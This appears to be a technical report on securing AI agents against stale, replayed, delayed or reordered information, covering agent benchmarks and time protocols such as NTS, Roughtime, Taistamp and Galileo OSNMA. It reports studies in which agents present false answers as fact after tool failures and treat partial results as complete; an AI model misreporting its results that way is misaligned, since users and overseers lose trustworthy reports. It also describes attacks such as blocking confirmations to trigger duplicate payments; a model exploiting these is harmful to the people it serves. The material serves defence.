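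The simplest defence is a barrier, where the harness waits for all the results and then passes them to the model together in a fixed order. With the barrier, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude never chose the attacker's candidate in either task. The model may still be sensitive to order, but the attacker no longer controls that order. Vashagh also tested a defence that runs the model on all six possible orders and accepts an answer only if at least four runs agree. On the backup task, Claude split three to three in all ten trials, so this defence never produced a decision.

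A barrier makes the decision wait until every expected result has arrived, so an attacker can delay it by holding back just one. The harness needs a limit on how long it will wait and a rule for what to do when that limit is reached.

### When the facts change between the check and the action

Suppose that at 09:01 on Monday the agent reads that the change freeze has ended. While it spends 20 seconds preparing the renewal, the release manager posts an extension, which the agent misses. The notice was genuine and current when the agent read it. Programmers call this kind of weakness "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU.

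Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench to find out how common time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) vulnerabilities are in agents' work. They started with AgentDojo's 97 agent tasks, which involve banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. After they removed tasks about malicious instructions and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, 66 remained. They judged that in 56 of these, a later call depends on data that an earlier call read being unchanged. They didn't change anything between the calls, so the benchmark shows where an attack is possible, not how often one would succeed.

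They tested three defences with GPT-4o:

| Defence | How it works | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the request to discourage checking first and acting later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring | Software watches for pairs of tools that GPT-4o has labelled as risky | Detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions, and 14% in the agent's own plans |
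| Tool fusing | One combined tool does the check and the action, with no model step in between | The average gap in the Slack tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

Using all three together reduced the share of completed runs with the weakness from 12% to 8%. The 12% is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It may count only what the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, which is 12% of 66. Tool fusing had by far the largest effect, but it depends on the same labels as the monitor, so it does not fuse risky pairs that GPT-4o missed.

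*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents by changing web pages after the agent had looked at them but before it acted. In one test, an agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had looked. All ten open-source browser agents failed every test in which data changed or a code expired, and seven also clicked the wrong item when the page layout moved.

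Warning one of these agents in its prompt made no difference. Checking the page for changes immediately before each action stopped the problem in all 14 test cases, each run ten times. This left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action, compared with the several seconds the agent's reasoning had left before.

The company that receives the agent's request can close even that gap by doing the check itself. The agent's order can include a maximum price of $600, so the ticket seller's server can refuse it if the price has risen to $700. In the certificate job, the renewal tool could check for the freeze when it runs, regardless of what the agent read earlier. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) applies the same standard to evaluation, judging a decision as of when the agent carries it out rather than when the agent makes it.

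### Genuine results that come back

Harnesses store tool results so that an agent can resume after a crash, and a stored result can end up in the wrong task. In *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave agents stored results from other tasks. For example, an agent asked to cancel one order received the genuine status of a different order. Across eight models, three agent frameworks and seven kinds of task, an average of 65% of runs ended in a wrong state. The rate ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 5 to 97% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

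A model that resists malicious instructions can still act on a replayed approval, because the approval contains nothing suspicious. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 often acted on replayed results, but they never acted wrongly when the researchers added an explicit malicious instruction to the same results.

Agents did even worse when the result concerned the right file but was out of date, already used or too early. In each condition, at least 21 of the 24 combinations of model and framework failed every time. Labels helped only partly. GPT-5.5's failure rate fell from 100% to 60% when it could see that a result was very old, and it fell to 20% when the model read that someone had revoked the approval.

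Blocking a message can also make an agent repeat an action. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) had models carry out 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, and then left the outcome uncertain. The models proposed the same action again in 58% of cases when the confirmation was missing and in 46% after a timeout. An attacker who blocks only the confirmation of a payment may therefore get the agent to pay twice.

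Single-use tokens don't prevent this because, after the system rejects the old token, the agent asks again and receives a new one for the same permission. Xu and colleagues instead keep a permanent record of each permission and how many times the user has allowed the action. Every retry carries the same identifier (an idempotency key), and the payment service returns its earlier answer when it recognises the key. With this design, none of the 4,036 repeated requests led to a second payment or other duplicate action. If the service ignores the key, a crash at the wrong moment can still cause a duplicate.

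Some actions are designed to be harmless when repeated. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends instructions such as "set position to X" instead of "increase by X".

### Nonces, sequence numbers and expiry times

Time protocols use nonces to reject replies recorded earlier. A harness can protect tool calls in a similar way by giving each call an identifier and rejecting any result with a different one. In Zhi and colleagues' tests on email and file sharing, this eliminated GPT-5.5's replay errors and blocked no legitimate actions. A check that only confirmed that a result concerned the right file stopped results from other tasks but not duplicates.

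The agent also needs a local timer, because an attacker can delay a reply that contains the correct nonce. If the agent waited 45 seconds for the reply, the information in it may be up to 45 seconds old.

Sequence numbers suit notices that nobody requested. The sender numbers its messages, signs the number along with the text, and the receiver accepts message n only if

n > n_last,

where n_last is the highest number it has accepted so far. This exposes replayed and reordered messages, and a gap in the numbers shows that something is missing. It can't show that the newest message is missing. If the agent has notice 12 and an attacker blocks notice 13, nothing looks wrong until notice 14 arrives. The receiver must also store n_last safely, since a harness restored from an old backup would accept old notices again.

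Checking an expiry time requires a correct clock, but no reply or record of earlier messages. The message stays usable until it expires, and *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, acknowledges that expiry alone doesn't stop a replay during that period. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which person authorised an agent, gives each token an expiry time and also restricts it to one session. Its tokens last 24 hours by default, but it advises lifetimes of minutes where security matters more.

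### A "market open" message valid for 60 seconds

In *I Built an MCP Server That Signs Market Data for 28 Exchanges*, Headless Oracle describes a service that sends trading agents signed messages about whether a stock exchange is open. The example message for the New York Stock Exchange is issued at 15:30:00 and expires at 15:31:00. Suppose an attacker records this message and the exchange halts trading at 15:30:20.

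The agent accepts the message if the signature verifies and

issue time ≤ agent's time ≤ expiry time.

The attacker replays it 45 seconds after issue, or waits until 75 seconds. The result also depends on the agent's clock:

| Replay | Correct clock | Clock 20 seconds slow | Clock 20 seconds fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 45 seconds | Accepts (age 45) | Accepts (age 25) | Rejects (age 65) |
| After 75 seconds | Rejects (age 75) | Accepts (age 55) | Rejects (age 95) |

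With a correct clock, the replay at 45 seconds works, and the agent sends an order to a halted market. Expiry limits the attacker to 60 seconds but does not prevent the attack. A ten-second lifetime would leave less time for replay, but the agent would have to fetch messages more often, and small clock errors or network delays would make it reject genuine ones.

The example message has no nonce. If the agent had sent one with a new request, it would have rejected the replay at 45 seconds but still accepted a genuine reply delayed by 45 seconds.

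The message can also expire while the agent reasons. Jiang and colleagues give 5 to 15 seconds as typical for one reasoning step, so an agent that accepts the message at 45 seconds and takes two steps may place its order too late. The software that submits the order should therefore check the expiry time again.

### Ordering events without a wall clock

Timestamps from different machines can put events in the wrong order even without an attacker. In *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a language model in a chain of programs on separate machines and shifted the timestamps of one program. The records stayed consistent when the shift was 3 ms or less. At 5 ms, some messages appeared to arrive before they were sent, although the system's output was still correct. Messages can appear in this impossible order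 when two clocks differ by more than the message's travel time.

A logical clock, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced, avoids the problem by counting events. Each participant keeps a number ℓ, adds one at each event and attaches the number to its messages. On receiving a message, it sets

ℓ ← max(ℓ, ℓ_received) + 1.

Suppose the release manager's agent sends the freeze extension with the number 7, while the certificate agent's own number is 4. When the certificate agent receives the extension, it sets its number to max(4, 7) + 1 = 8. Anything it does in response has a higher number than the extension, so a record numbered 5 can't be a response to it. But a higher number doesn't prove that a record is a response. Two agents that have never exchanged messages can have any numbers, so the lower one doesn't show who acted first.

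*AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a protocol for agents with different owners. Each agent signs records of what it does. A record includes the logical clock, the agent's own sequence number, and hashes of the earlier records it follows. If an agent signs two different records with the same sequence number, the pair proves that the agent has given out conflicting histories, and the other agents reject its later records. AEP uses ordinary time only for network timeouts, because counting events can't measure how long a reply has taken.

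For the same reason, the certificate agent can't use a logical clock to determine when Monday 09:00 has come. A logical clock can also be vulnerable to a dishonest agent, which could attach an enormous number to a message and make every receiver's clock jump past it. AEP uses the logical clock to determine which information is stale, so such a jump might make everyone else's information look old. AEP's conditions for accepting a record cover the signature, sequence number and earlier records, but not the size of the jump. Wang and colleagues didn't test AEP without these records, so its good results in simulations don't show how much the logical clock contributes.

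### When nothing arrives

An agent can notice when a question it asked goes unanswered, but it can't notice a missing freeze extension this way, because most freezes aren't extended and silence is normal. The release manager's system could solve this by sending a signed, numbered "no change" message every hour. If messages were blocked, the agent would then notice one missing within about an hour.

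Models don't reliably handle even an obvious failure. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made tools fail in 2,100 runs with four models. After a timeout, 60% of runs ended with a correct answer, 25% with no answer or an admission of failure, and 15% with a false answer presented as fact. Each retry after a timeout had an even chance of success, so models would probably answer correctly less often if an attacker blocked every retry.

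Incomplete data caused more trouble than missing data. When a tool returned only part of its result, 38% of runs ended with a false answer, mostly because the agent treated the partial result as complete. A signature covering the complete result would reveal that part was missing, but it would not expose an old result replayed in full. Agents have trouble with old results too. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents with faults such as timeouts and week-old values. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong result.

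With error rates like these, the harness should have a fixed rule for missing messages and not leave the response to the model.

### Continuing, stopping or asking a person

Suppose the harness verified the time at noon on Saturday and nothing from the time server has arrived since. It can continue by adding the elapsed time from a monotonic timer, a local counter that only moves forward. If the last reading was wrong by at most u and the timer drifts by at most r per day, then after d days the true time lies within

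last reading + d ± (u + r × d).

With u = 1 second and r = 5 seconds per day, the uncertainty on Monday at 09:00 is about 10 seconds. An agent that waits until its estimate reads 09:00:11 can be sure that 09:00 has passed. If it used the last reading without adding the elapsed time, it would think it was still Saturday noon.

A timer can't show whether the release manager has extended the freeze. How long an old answer remains usable depends on the subject. Cheng and colleagues told the people judging their test conversations that a stock price may need rechecking within seconds, while a list of United Nations members may need it only about once a year. An attacker has the most reason to block messages when there is news to hide, so changes may be more common during a blockage than at other times, and the harness should allow for that.

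An agent that stops when it lacks fresh information avoids acting on old information, but anyone who can block messages can halt it. Headless Oracle tells agents to treat an unknown market status as closed, so an attacker who blocks Headless Oracle's messages for longer than 60 seconds can stop an agent from trading, including from selling shares that are losing value. Jiang and colleagues' page check has a similar weakness because a page that keeps changing can prevent every action, and even harmless advertisements can trigger the check.

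A stop does less damage if the harness explains it to the agent. In Xu and colleagues' tests, agents safely completed 9 of 100 attacked tasks when they received no structured reason for a refusal, 37 when they received one, and 55 when they also used it to replan.

Asking a person is useful mainly because the person may have another source; the administrator could telephone the release manager, for example. But an attacker may be able to block the question too, or cause so many false alarms that the administrator stops reading them. The person also needs time to answer. The certificate job allows up to 51 hours after the freeze ends, but a trading agent may have less than a minute.

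| Response | What an attacker gains by blocking messages | In the certificate job |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The agent acts on old information | It renews on Monday despite an extension it never received |
| Stop | The agent does nothing | The certificate expires on Wednesday at noon |
| Ask a person | A delay, and extra work for the person | The administrator telephones the manager, if the question gets through |

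None of these studies compares the three responses under the same attack, so the choice has to rest on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the manager has extended the freeze, F the cost of renewing during a freeze and O the cost of an expired certificate. Just before noon on Wednesday, renewing is cheaper on average if

p × F < O.

If an outage would do more harm than breaking the freeze, this holds for every p, and blocking the extension gains the attacker nothing. The calculation is different on Monday morning, because waiting does almost no harm and the agent can still ask. The administrator has to decide this in advance, since the original instruction forbids any change before the freeze ends and a blocked agent may have no way to ask for an exception.

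## How can an agent get a clock reading that it can verify?

A harness can use a monotonic timer to count forward from a verified time, but it must first get that time from another source. A time server with a secure connection could provide it, but the harness already needs the date to check the server's certificate.

This circularity usually goes unnoticed, because a clock that is a few minutes out is good enough for checking a certificate. It causes trouble when a machine starts up without the correct date, or after an attacker has moved its clock. If the clock is two years behind, the harness rejects the genuine time server because its certificate does not appear to be valid yet. The NTP client Chrony has an option to skip the date check for a set number of clock updates. This solves the problem but also lets anyone who has stolen the private key of an expired certificate pose as the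 server.

### A nonce and a key known in advance

A client can authenticate a time server without using dates if the developer stores the server's public key pk with it beforehand. The exchange then has three steps:

1. The client generates a nonce N, starts a monotonic timer and sends N to the server.
2. The server replies with its time T, the uncertainty r of its clock, and the signature s = Sign(sk, N ‖ T ‖ r).
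3. The client stops the timer, which now reads d, and runs Verify(pk, N ‖ T ‖ r, s).

A valid signature shows that someone with the server's private key signed the reply after the client sent its request. If the client instead rejected any reply older than, say, ten seconds, it would already need a roughly correct clock to judge the reply's age. Mery and Nagy (2026) point out this circularity in *Taistamp*, a proposal for signed time over the web.

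The nonce must be unpredictable. An attacker who could guess Monday's nonce on Saturday could send it to the server, keep the signed reply and deliver it on Monday. The harness should therefore get the nonce from the operating system's random number generator rather than from the model, since the "random" numbers language models write are often easy to guess.

If clients store a key without dates, a thief who steals the key can use it until someone replaces it in every client. A certificate's end date would limit how long the thief could use it.

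### How much a signed reading tells the client

When the server signed its reply, the true time was between T − r and T + r, provided the server was honest about its uncertainty. It signed at some point after the request left and before the reply arrived. The time x between signing and receipt therefore satisfies 0 ≤ x ≤ d. Adding x to the true time at signing gives

T − r ≤ true time at receipt ≤ T + r + d.

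Suppose T = 12:00:00, r = 1 second and d = 4 seconds. When the reply arrives, the time is between 11:59:59 and 12:00:05. The best single estimate is the midpoint, 12:00:02, which can be wrong by at most three seconds.

If an attacker holds the same reply for an hour, the interval becomes 11:59:59 to 13:00:05, which is much wider but still contains the true time. The client can ask again, or reject any reply that takes longer than a chosen limit.

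The harness should use the lower end of the interval for rules that set an earliest time and the upper end for deadlines. For "no changes before Monday at 09:00", it should wait until the lower end has passed that time. For a certificate that expires on Wednesday at noon, it should act before the upper end reaches noon. A delayed reply can then make the agent wait too long or hurry unnecessarily, but it can't make the agent change the server during the freeze.

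The derivation depends on a timer that runs throughout the exchange. On Linux, the timer CLOCK_MONOTONIC stops while the machine is asleep, but CLOCK_BOOTTIME keeps running. If a laptop sleeps for an hour while it waits for a reply, CLOCK_MONOTONIC gives a value of d that is an hour too small, and the true time may be later than the upper end of the interval.

### Network Time Security

Network Time Security (NTS) adds authentication to NTP. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 8915 in September 2020. It works as follows:

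1. The client opens a connection to a key exchange server using TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and checks the server's certificate.
2. Both sides derive two secret keys from the connection, one for requests and one for replies.
3. The server sends the client several cookies. Each contains the two keys in encrypted form, which only the server can read. The TLS connection then closes.
4. The client sends an ordinary NTP request with three additions: a nonce, one of the cookies, and an authentication code made with the request key.
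5. The time server decrypts the cookie to recover the keys and checks the request. It sends back the time, the same nonce, a new cookie and a code made with the reply key.
6. The client checks the code and the nonce, then calculates its clock offset with the usual NTP formula.

With the cookies, the server doesn't have to store the keys of millions of clients. The client uses each cookie only once, so someone watching the traffic can't use a cookie to recognise a laptop that has moved to another network.

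The slow public-key calculations all happen in the TLS connection, so they don't disturb the timing measurement. *Authenticated time for detecting GNSS attacks* (2022) tested three NTS servers in Sweden for six hours. The average offset was about 1 millisecond (ms) and the average round trip about 28 ms. With that round trip, someone delaying packets could cause an error of at most 14 ms without making the exchange take longer than usual.

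NTS doesn't remove the circularity, because its first step requires a certificate check. Nijveld mentions this circular dependency in a footnote in *Could you tell me the time?*, a talk about securing NTP. A client that already knows roughly what the date is can do the check, but one that doesn't also needs another protocol.

NTS also can't expose a dishonest server. The code in the reply works like a MAC, so the client can't prove to anyone else that the server wrote the reply. RDEM Systems' *Must NTS be proven end to end?* (2026) explains that NTS authenticates only the exchange between the client and its server. It doesn't cover how the server got the time, so if someone spoofs the server's satellite receiver, the client gets an authenticated false time.

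Servers also give the wrong time without being attacked. *BigTime* (Huppert, Moura and colleagues, 2026) measured seven large time services and found that three of Microsoft's servers were out of sync by up to 50 ms for several hours, an error that authentication would not have prevented.

### How widely NTS was available in 2026

Most devices couldn't get authenticated time from their default server. Of the seven services in Huppert and colleagues' study, only Cloudflare and Ubuntu supported Network Time Security (NTS). At least 6.6 billion devices use servers run by Apple, Google or Microsoft by default, and none of those companies offered NTS. iPhone users can't choose a different server.

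A count of individual servers gives a similar impression. RDEM Systems' *World map of NTP and NTS* reports that 310 of the 5,968 machines it measured (about 5%) provided NTS on 25 October 2026. The company tested each server from six networks. It required a complete key exchange followed by an authenticated reply, which is stricter than checking for an open port. In August, it had found ten servers that completed the key exchange but did not provide the security they advertised.

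The 5% is a share of the servers RDEM Systems knew about, and it had searched some countries more thoroughly than others. Europe had 217 of the 310. The company is not a neutral observer, since it operates 17 of the NTS servers, including nearly half of those in France, but it publishes the data for others to check. The percentage is also a poor guide to how many devices use NTS, because a single server can serve a huge number of clients.

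The NTP Pool is hard to convert to Network Time Security (NTS) because clients reach all its servers under one name. Thousands of volunteers would need certificates for that name, and any of them could then impersonate the others. Venhoek, Nijveld and Schoolderman (2026), in *NTS extensions for enabling pools*, propose a single key exchange server that passes clients on to the volunteers' time servers. The proposal was still a working draft in July 2026.

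Client software is less of an obstacle. Chrony, NTPsec and ntpd-rs all support NTS, though Nijveld knew of no client for the simplified form of NTP that supports it. An agent in a container uses the host machine's clock, so the administrator has to set up NTS on the host. The network must also let the key exchange through. According to Märdian (2025), in *PSA*, the key exchange uses TCP port 4460, while the time itself still travels over UDP port 123. A company firewall that permits only ordinary NTP will therefore block the key exchange.

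### Roughtime

Roughtime is less precise than NTS, but unlike NTS, it works for a client that has no idea of the date and lets the client prove to others that two servers gave incompatible times. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026), the protocol's specification, has the client store a list of servers and their long-term public keys. The exchange then follows the three steps with the nonce described above.

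**Batched signatures.** Signing every reply separately would be expensive for a busy server, so Roughtime allows one signature to cover many requests. The server arranges the requests in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. Suppose four clients send requests with hashes a, b, c and d. Leaving out some fixed prefix bytes, the server computes

left = H(a ‖ b), right = H(c ‖ d), root = H(left ‖ right),

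and signs the root together with the time. It sends the third client the values d and "left". That client already knows c, so it can compute the root and check that the signature covers its own request. Each doubling of the batch adds one 32-byte hash to the reply. A batch of 1,024 requests needs one signature and ten hashes per client.

Each signed reply includes a radius, the r in the interval above. The server asserts that the true time was within r seconds of T when it processed the request. The radius is a whole number of seconds and can't be zero, so the interval is always at least two seconds wide. Servers without leap second information should use a radius of at least 3 seconds.

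**Temporary keys.** The long-term key signs a certificate for a temporary key, which signs the time. The temporary key is valid between two dates, so the operator can keep the long-term key off machines exposed to the internet. The client checks that T lies between those dates, which needs no clock because T and the dates are all in the reply. But a thief with an old temporary key can still sign times from the period when it was valid, and a client without a clock can't tell that the period is over. Ladd and Dansarie therefore tell clients to ask at least three servers with different operators, chosen at random from the list.

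The client puts these questions in a chain. The first nonce is random, and each later one depends on the previous reply:

nonce₂ = H(reply₁ ‖ random value).

The second server can't have signed this nonce before the first reply existed, so the order of the signatures is provable. For any earlier reply i and later reply j, the times must satisfy

Tᵢ − rᵢ ≤ Tⱼ + rⱼ.

Suppose the harness asks three servers at noon on Saturday, and server B wants the agent to think the freeze has ended:

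| Order | Server | Signed time | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Saturday 12:00:00 | 1 second |
| 2 | B | Monday 10:00:00 | 1 second |
| 3 | C | Saturday 12:00:01 | 1 second |

B's reply puts the time at Monday 09:59:59 or later. C signed after B, but its reply puts the time at Saturday 12:00:02 or earlier. They can't both be right, and anyone with the servers' public keys can confirm the contradiction from the saved messages.

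If B had come last, the three replies would have looked consistent, as though the harness had waited 46 hours before asking B. The harness's timer would show that it hadn't, but an outsider has no reason to trust that timer. So the client queries the servers twice in the same order. On the second pass, A signs a Saturday time after B has signed a Monday one, which completes the proof.

A dishonest client can't use this method to frame honest servers. It can wait as long as it likes between requests, but that only makes the next timestamp later, which the rule allows.

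The proof shows that at least one of two servers was wrong, but not which one. In the example, A and C agree, so B is probably wrong, but two servers working together could make an honest one look wrong. If all three gave the same false time, there would be no contradiction. A server could also avoid contradictions by giving a radius of several days, so the harness should reject a radius larger than it can use. Ladd and Dansarie don't specify who would judge reports of false times and remove bad servers from the lists, but they suggest that an online forum might be enough.

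Roughtime has no error messages, because NTP's unauthenticated Kiss-o'-Death messages let attackers stop clients from using a server. Roughtime servers are also supposed to send an occasional reply with a wrong time and an invalid signature. A client that skips the signature check will then sometimes get the wrong time, which gives its developer a chance to notice the missing check before an attacker does.

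Roughtime can help the other protocols. A client without a date can use it to check the certificate of an NTS server, which solves NTS's starting problem. A client can also use it to filter ordinary NTP times. The client counts forward from the Roughtime reading, widens the interval to allow for the timer's drift, and rejects any NTP time outside it. With the earlier reading and a timer that drifts by five seconds a day, the interval would be 16 seconds wide after a day. This filter would have stopped every attack in Konjerla and colleagues' tests, where the smallest false shift was 900 seconds.

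The IETF's steering group approved Roughtime as an Experimental RFC on 17 March 2026. McDonald (2026) passed on the announcement in *Document Action*, with comments that Roughtime is accurate to about ten seconds and that cloud companies and content delivery networks already use it widely. On 27 March, IANA, which assigns protocol numbers, opened a registry for it, *Roughtime* (2026). The registry cites Ladd and Dansarie's draft because there was no RFC number yet. The draft was with the RFC Editor at the end of March, and there is no sign of a published RFC since.

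An experimental RFC is a specification published for people to try out and is not an internet standard. Several implementations exist, according to the announcement, and operators on the *proto roughtime* mailing list have reported live servers. A developer still has to find at least three suitable servers run by different operators and keep the list of keys up to date.

### Taistamp

Some agents run where they can make web requests but can't run an NTP client, for example in a cloud service that starts a program for each request. Mery and Nagy designed Taistamp for programs of this kind. The client fetches a fixed web address and includes a nonce. The server returns the time in 25 characters, along with a signature over

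- a label that identifies the protocol and its version
- the time
- the server's figure for the current number of leap seconds
- the name of the key that made the signature, and the length of that name
- the client's nonce.

Taistamp gives the time in International Atomic Time (TAI), which has no leap seconds. In the draft's example, TAI is 37 seconds ahead of UTC, the basis of ordinary civil time. A harness that treated the TAI reading as UTC would end the freeze 37 seconds early. The reply contains no radius, so the client has to assume a value for r. Many servers can measure time only to the millisecond, and the delay on the web connection adds uncertainty.

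Roughtime clients need an update when a server changes its long-term key. Taistamp avoids this by publishing keys in DNS. The client looks up the key's name under the server's domain and uses whatever public key it finds. It then assigns the reply one of four trust levels:

| Level | Condition | What an attacker on the network can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (signed) | The nonce matches and the signature is valid | Delay the reply |
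| 1 (unique) | The nonce matches, but there is no usable signature or key | Supply any time and copy the nonce into the reply |
| 0 (plain) | The reply contains no nonce | Supply any time, or replay an old reply |
| −1 (inconsistent) | The nonce is wrong or the signature fails | Keep the client from getting a time, since it must reject the reply |

Mery and Nagy let each application decide which levels to accept. They describe a level 1 reply as fresh but unauthenticated. It is fresh if the only danger is an old reply in a web cache, but an active attacker can remove the signature from a genuine reply, change the time and keep the nonce, and the result is still level 1. A harness that needs protection from attackers should therefore accept only level 2.

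Even level 2 depends on DNS. An attacker who can plant a false DNS entry, as Jeitner and colleagues did, can substitute their own key and sign any time with it. Mery and Nagy acknowledge that without authenticated DNS, level 2 offers no stronger guarantee than level 1. They recommend DNSSEC, the system of signed DNS records. But DNSSEC signatures have start and end dates, so a client must already know the time to check them. SIDN's *Security for Network Time Protocol standardised in RFC 8915* identifies the machines that check DNSSEC signatures as the first candidates for NTS because they depend on correct time. A developer could store a Taistamp key in the harness instead, but would then have to update the harness when the key changes.

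Only the program that chose the nonce can tell that a signed reading is fresh. If the certificate agent passes its reading to a sub-agent, the sub-agent can verify the signature but can't tell whether the reading is a minute or a month old, so it should request its own.

Taistamp is an individual submission by Mery and Nagy, not a standard, and no IETF group has adopted it. The May 2026 draft expired on 20 November, apparently without a second version.

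*The TLS TimeToken Secure Protocol (tttps)* (Jorgen, 2026) describes a protocol in which an independent issuer signs a record of when it received the hash of some data, with an error bound based on at least three time sources. One intended use is settling disputes between agents about who acted first. The draft states that the protocol does not distribute time, so it belongs with file timestamps and can't replace a clock. The draft remains active until 30 January 2027 but isn't a standard either.

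### Galileo's authenticated signals

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, authenticates the data in its free public signal using Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which became an operational service in July 2025. A satellite can't exchange nonces with its users, because ordinary receivers can't transmit. It also can't share a secret MAC key with all its users, since any of them could then forge messages. The signal has too little capacity to carry a full digital signature with every message.

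OSNMA uses a method called TESLA, which makes a MAC key secret at first and public later:

1. The operator generates a chain of keys in which each key is the hash of the next, Kᵢ₋₁ = H(Kᵢ). It signs the first key in the chain, K₀, with a private key whose public counterpart receivers already have.
2. The satellite broadcasts its data and a MAC made with Kᵢ, which nobody outside the system knows yet.
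3. About 30 seconds later, the satellite broadcasts Kᵢ.
4. The receiver hashes Kᵢ repeatedly until it reaches a key it has already verified. If this works, it uses Kᵢ to check the MAC it stored earlier.

Nobody can work out Kᵢ from the earlier keys, because that would mean reversing the hash. But once the satellite has broadcast Kᵢ, anyone can use it to make a valid MAC for false data. The receiver must therefore be certain that the MAC arrived before the key became public. If R is the scheduled release time of the key, the receiver may accept a MAC only if

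latest possible time of arrival < R.

A receiver needs a roughly correct clock from another source to tell whether a MAC arrived before its key was released. Suppose the MAC arrives when the signed reading above puts the time between 11:59:59 and 12:00:05, and the satellite will release the key at 12:00:30. The receiver can safely store the MAC. If the reading had taken a minute longer to arrive, the latest possible time would be 12:01:05, and the receiver would have to discard the MAC. OSNMA also broadcasts some MACs whose keys follow about five minutes later, for receivers with less accurate clocks.

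If a receiver ignores the interval and trusts a single estimate, an attacker can make its clock 40 seconds slow by holding an NTS reply for 80 seconds. The receiver will then accept forgeries made with keys that are already public. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) describes the basic NTS procedure but warns against using it for this purpose. It sets limits on the receiver's clock error, and mentions rejecting exchanges with long round trips and querying several randomly chosen servers.

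OSNMA authenticates the content of a message but not its time of arrival, so an attacker can still record signals and retransmit them a few seconds late. The MACs remain valid if they arrive before the keys are due, and the receiver's clock falls behind by the same amount. An error of a few seconds would not matter for a freeze that lasts all weekend.

Few agents run on a machine with a satellite receiver, so an agent is more likely to benefit indirectly, when the operator of its time server uses a receiver that checks OSNMA.

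### Choosing between them

| System | Usual accuracy | A dishonest server | Delay | Jamming or blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTS | Milliseconds | The client can compare servers but can't prove a fault | Error of up to half the round trip | No new time |
| Roughtime | Seconds | Chained replies can prove that two servers disagree | Widens the interval | No new time |
| Taistamp | Milliseconds plus network delay | The client can compare servers, and signed replies are evidence of what each one said | Widens the interval | No new time, or an unsigned reply if the client accepts one |
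| Galileo with OSNMA | Well under a microsecond | The receiver has to trust the system's operator | Short delays can pass the check | No new time, and a nearby radio jammer is enough |

The certificate job needs very little accuracy, since waiting a few extra seconds on Monday hardly shortens the 51 hours available. Protection against forged time and dishonest servers matters far more, which favours Roughtime on technical grounds. NTS is much easier to adopt, since an administrator can install Chrony and choose a few NTS servers in an afternoon, and every program on the machine then benefits. The two also work well together, since the harness could check the NTS-synchronised clock against three Roughtime servers at startup and again just before it renews the certificate.

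No protocol can deliver the time through a blocked connection. If the client falls back to ordinary NTP whenever NTS fails, an attacker can block port 4460 and then forge the unauthenticated replies. The harness should refuse any time that comes without valid authentication and keep counting from its last verified reading.

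## How can a document prove when it existed and who made it?

An agent with a verified clock can establish that today is Saturday, but not whether a freeze notice in a shared folder dates from Friday or from last month. The date typed on the notice may be false, and some models favour documents with newer dates even when nobody has signed them. If the release manager signs the notice, the signature covers the typed date, but that date comes from the manager's own computer, and a thief with the manager's key could sign a notice with any date. A trusted timestamp comes from a third party with its own clock.

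### A signed receipt for a hash

Haber and Stornetta (1991), two researchers at Bellcore, an American telephone research company, worked out how such a service could operate. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* starts with a service that keeps a copy of every document and records when it arrived. Clients would have to let the service read their documents and trust it not to lose or damage them. If a client sends only the document's hash, the contents stay private. If the service signs the hash together with the time and returns the result, it doesn't have to store anything.

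Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, turned this idea into an internet standard, usually known as RFC 3161. They call the service a time-stamping authority. Suppose the release manager's software stamps the freeze notice on Friday at 16:00:

1. The software computes the notice's hash h and chooses a nonce N.
2. It sends the authority h, the name of the hash function and N. The notice stays inside the company.
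3. The authority reads the time T from its clock and returns a token. The token contains h, T, N, a serial number and, optionally, the accuracy a of the clock, with the authority's signature over all of them.
4. The software verifies the signature and confirms that the token contains the right h and N. It should also check that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate.
5. It saves the token with the notice.

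Anyone who later receives the notice and the token can hash the notice again, compare the result with h and verify the signature.

The standard forbids the authority from examining the hash beyond checking its length, and from naming the requester in the token. A token is therefore not evidence of who wrote the notice. To provide that evidence, the manager signs the notice and then has the authority stamp the signature. The signature connects the notice to the manager's key, and the token gives a time by which the signature existed.

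The order matters if someone steals the key. Suppose a thief copies the manager's key on Saturday morning and the company revokes the certificate at noon. The verifier accepts a signature if its token time T satisfies

certificate start ≤ T ≤ certificate end, and T < time of revocation.

Friday's notice passes, and anything the thief signs on Saturday afternoon fails, because an honest authority will only stamp it with an afternoon time. If the token covered the notice but not the signature, the thief could add a new signature to any text the company had stamped on Friday.

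A notice that the thief signs and stamps at 11:00, before the revocation, still passes the rule. Adams and colleagues mention that a verifier's policy can give signers a period to report a theft, and that a signature may not be certain until the period ends. An agent that has to act within the hour can't wait that long.

### What a token leaves open

A token shows that the file existed no later than T + a, but not how long before that it was created. Anyone can have a 2019 notice stamped today, so Haber and Stornetta advise treating a timestamp only as evidence that nobody has back-dated the document. An agent therefore can't assume that the freeze notice with the newest token is the current one.

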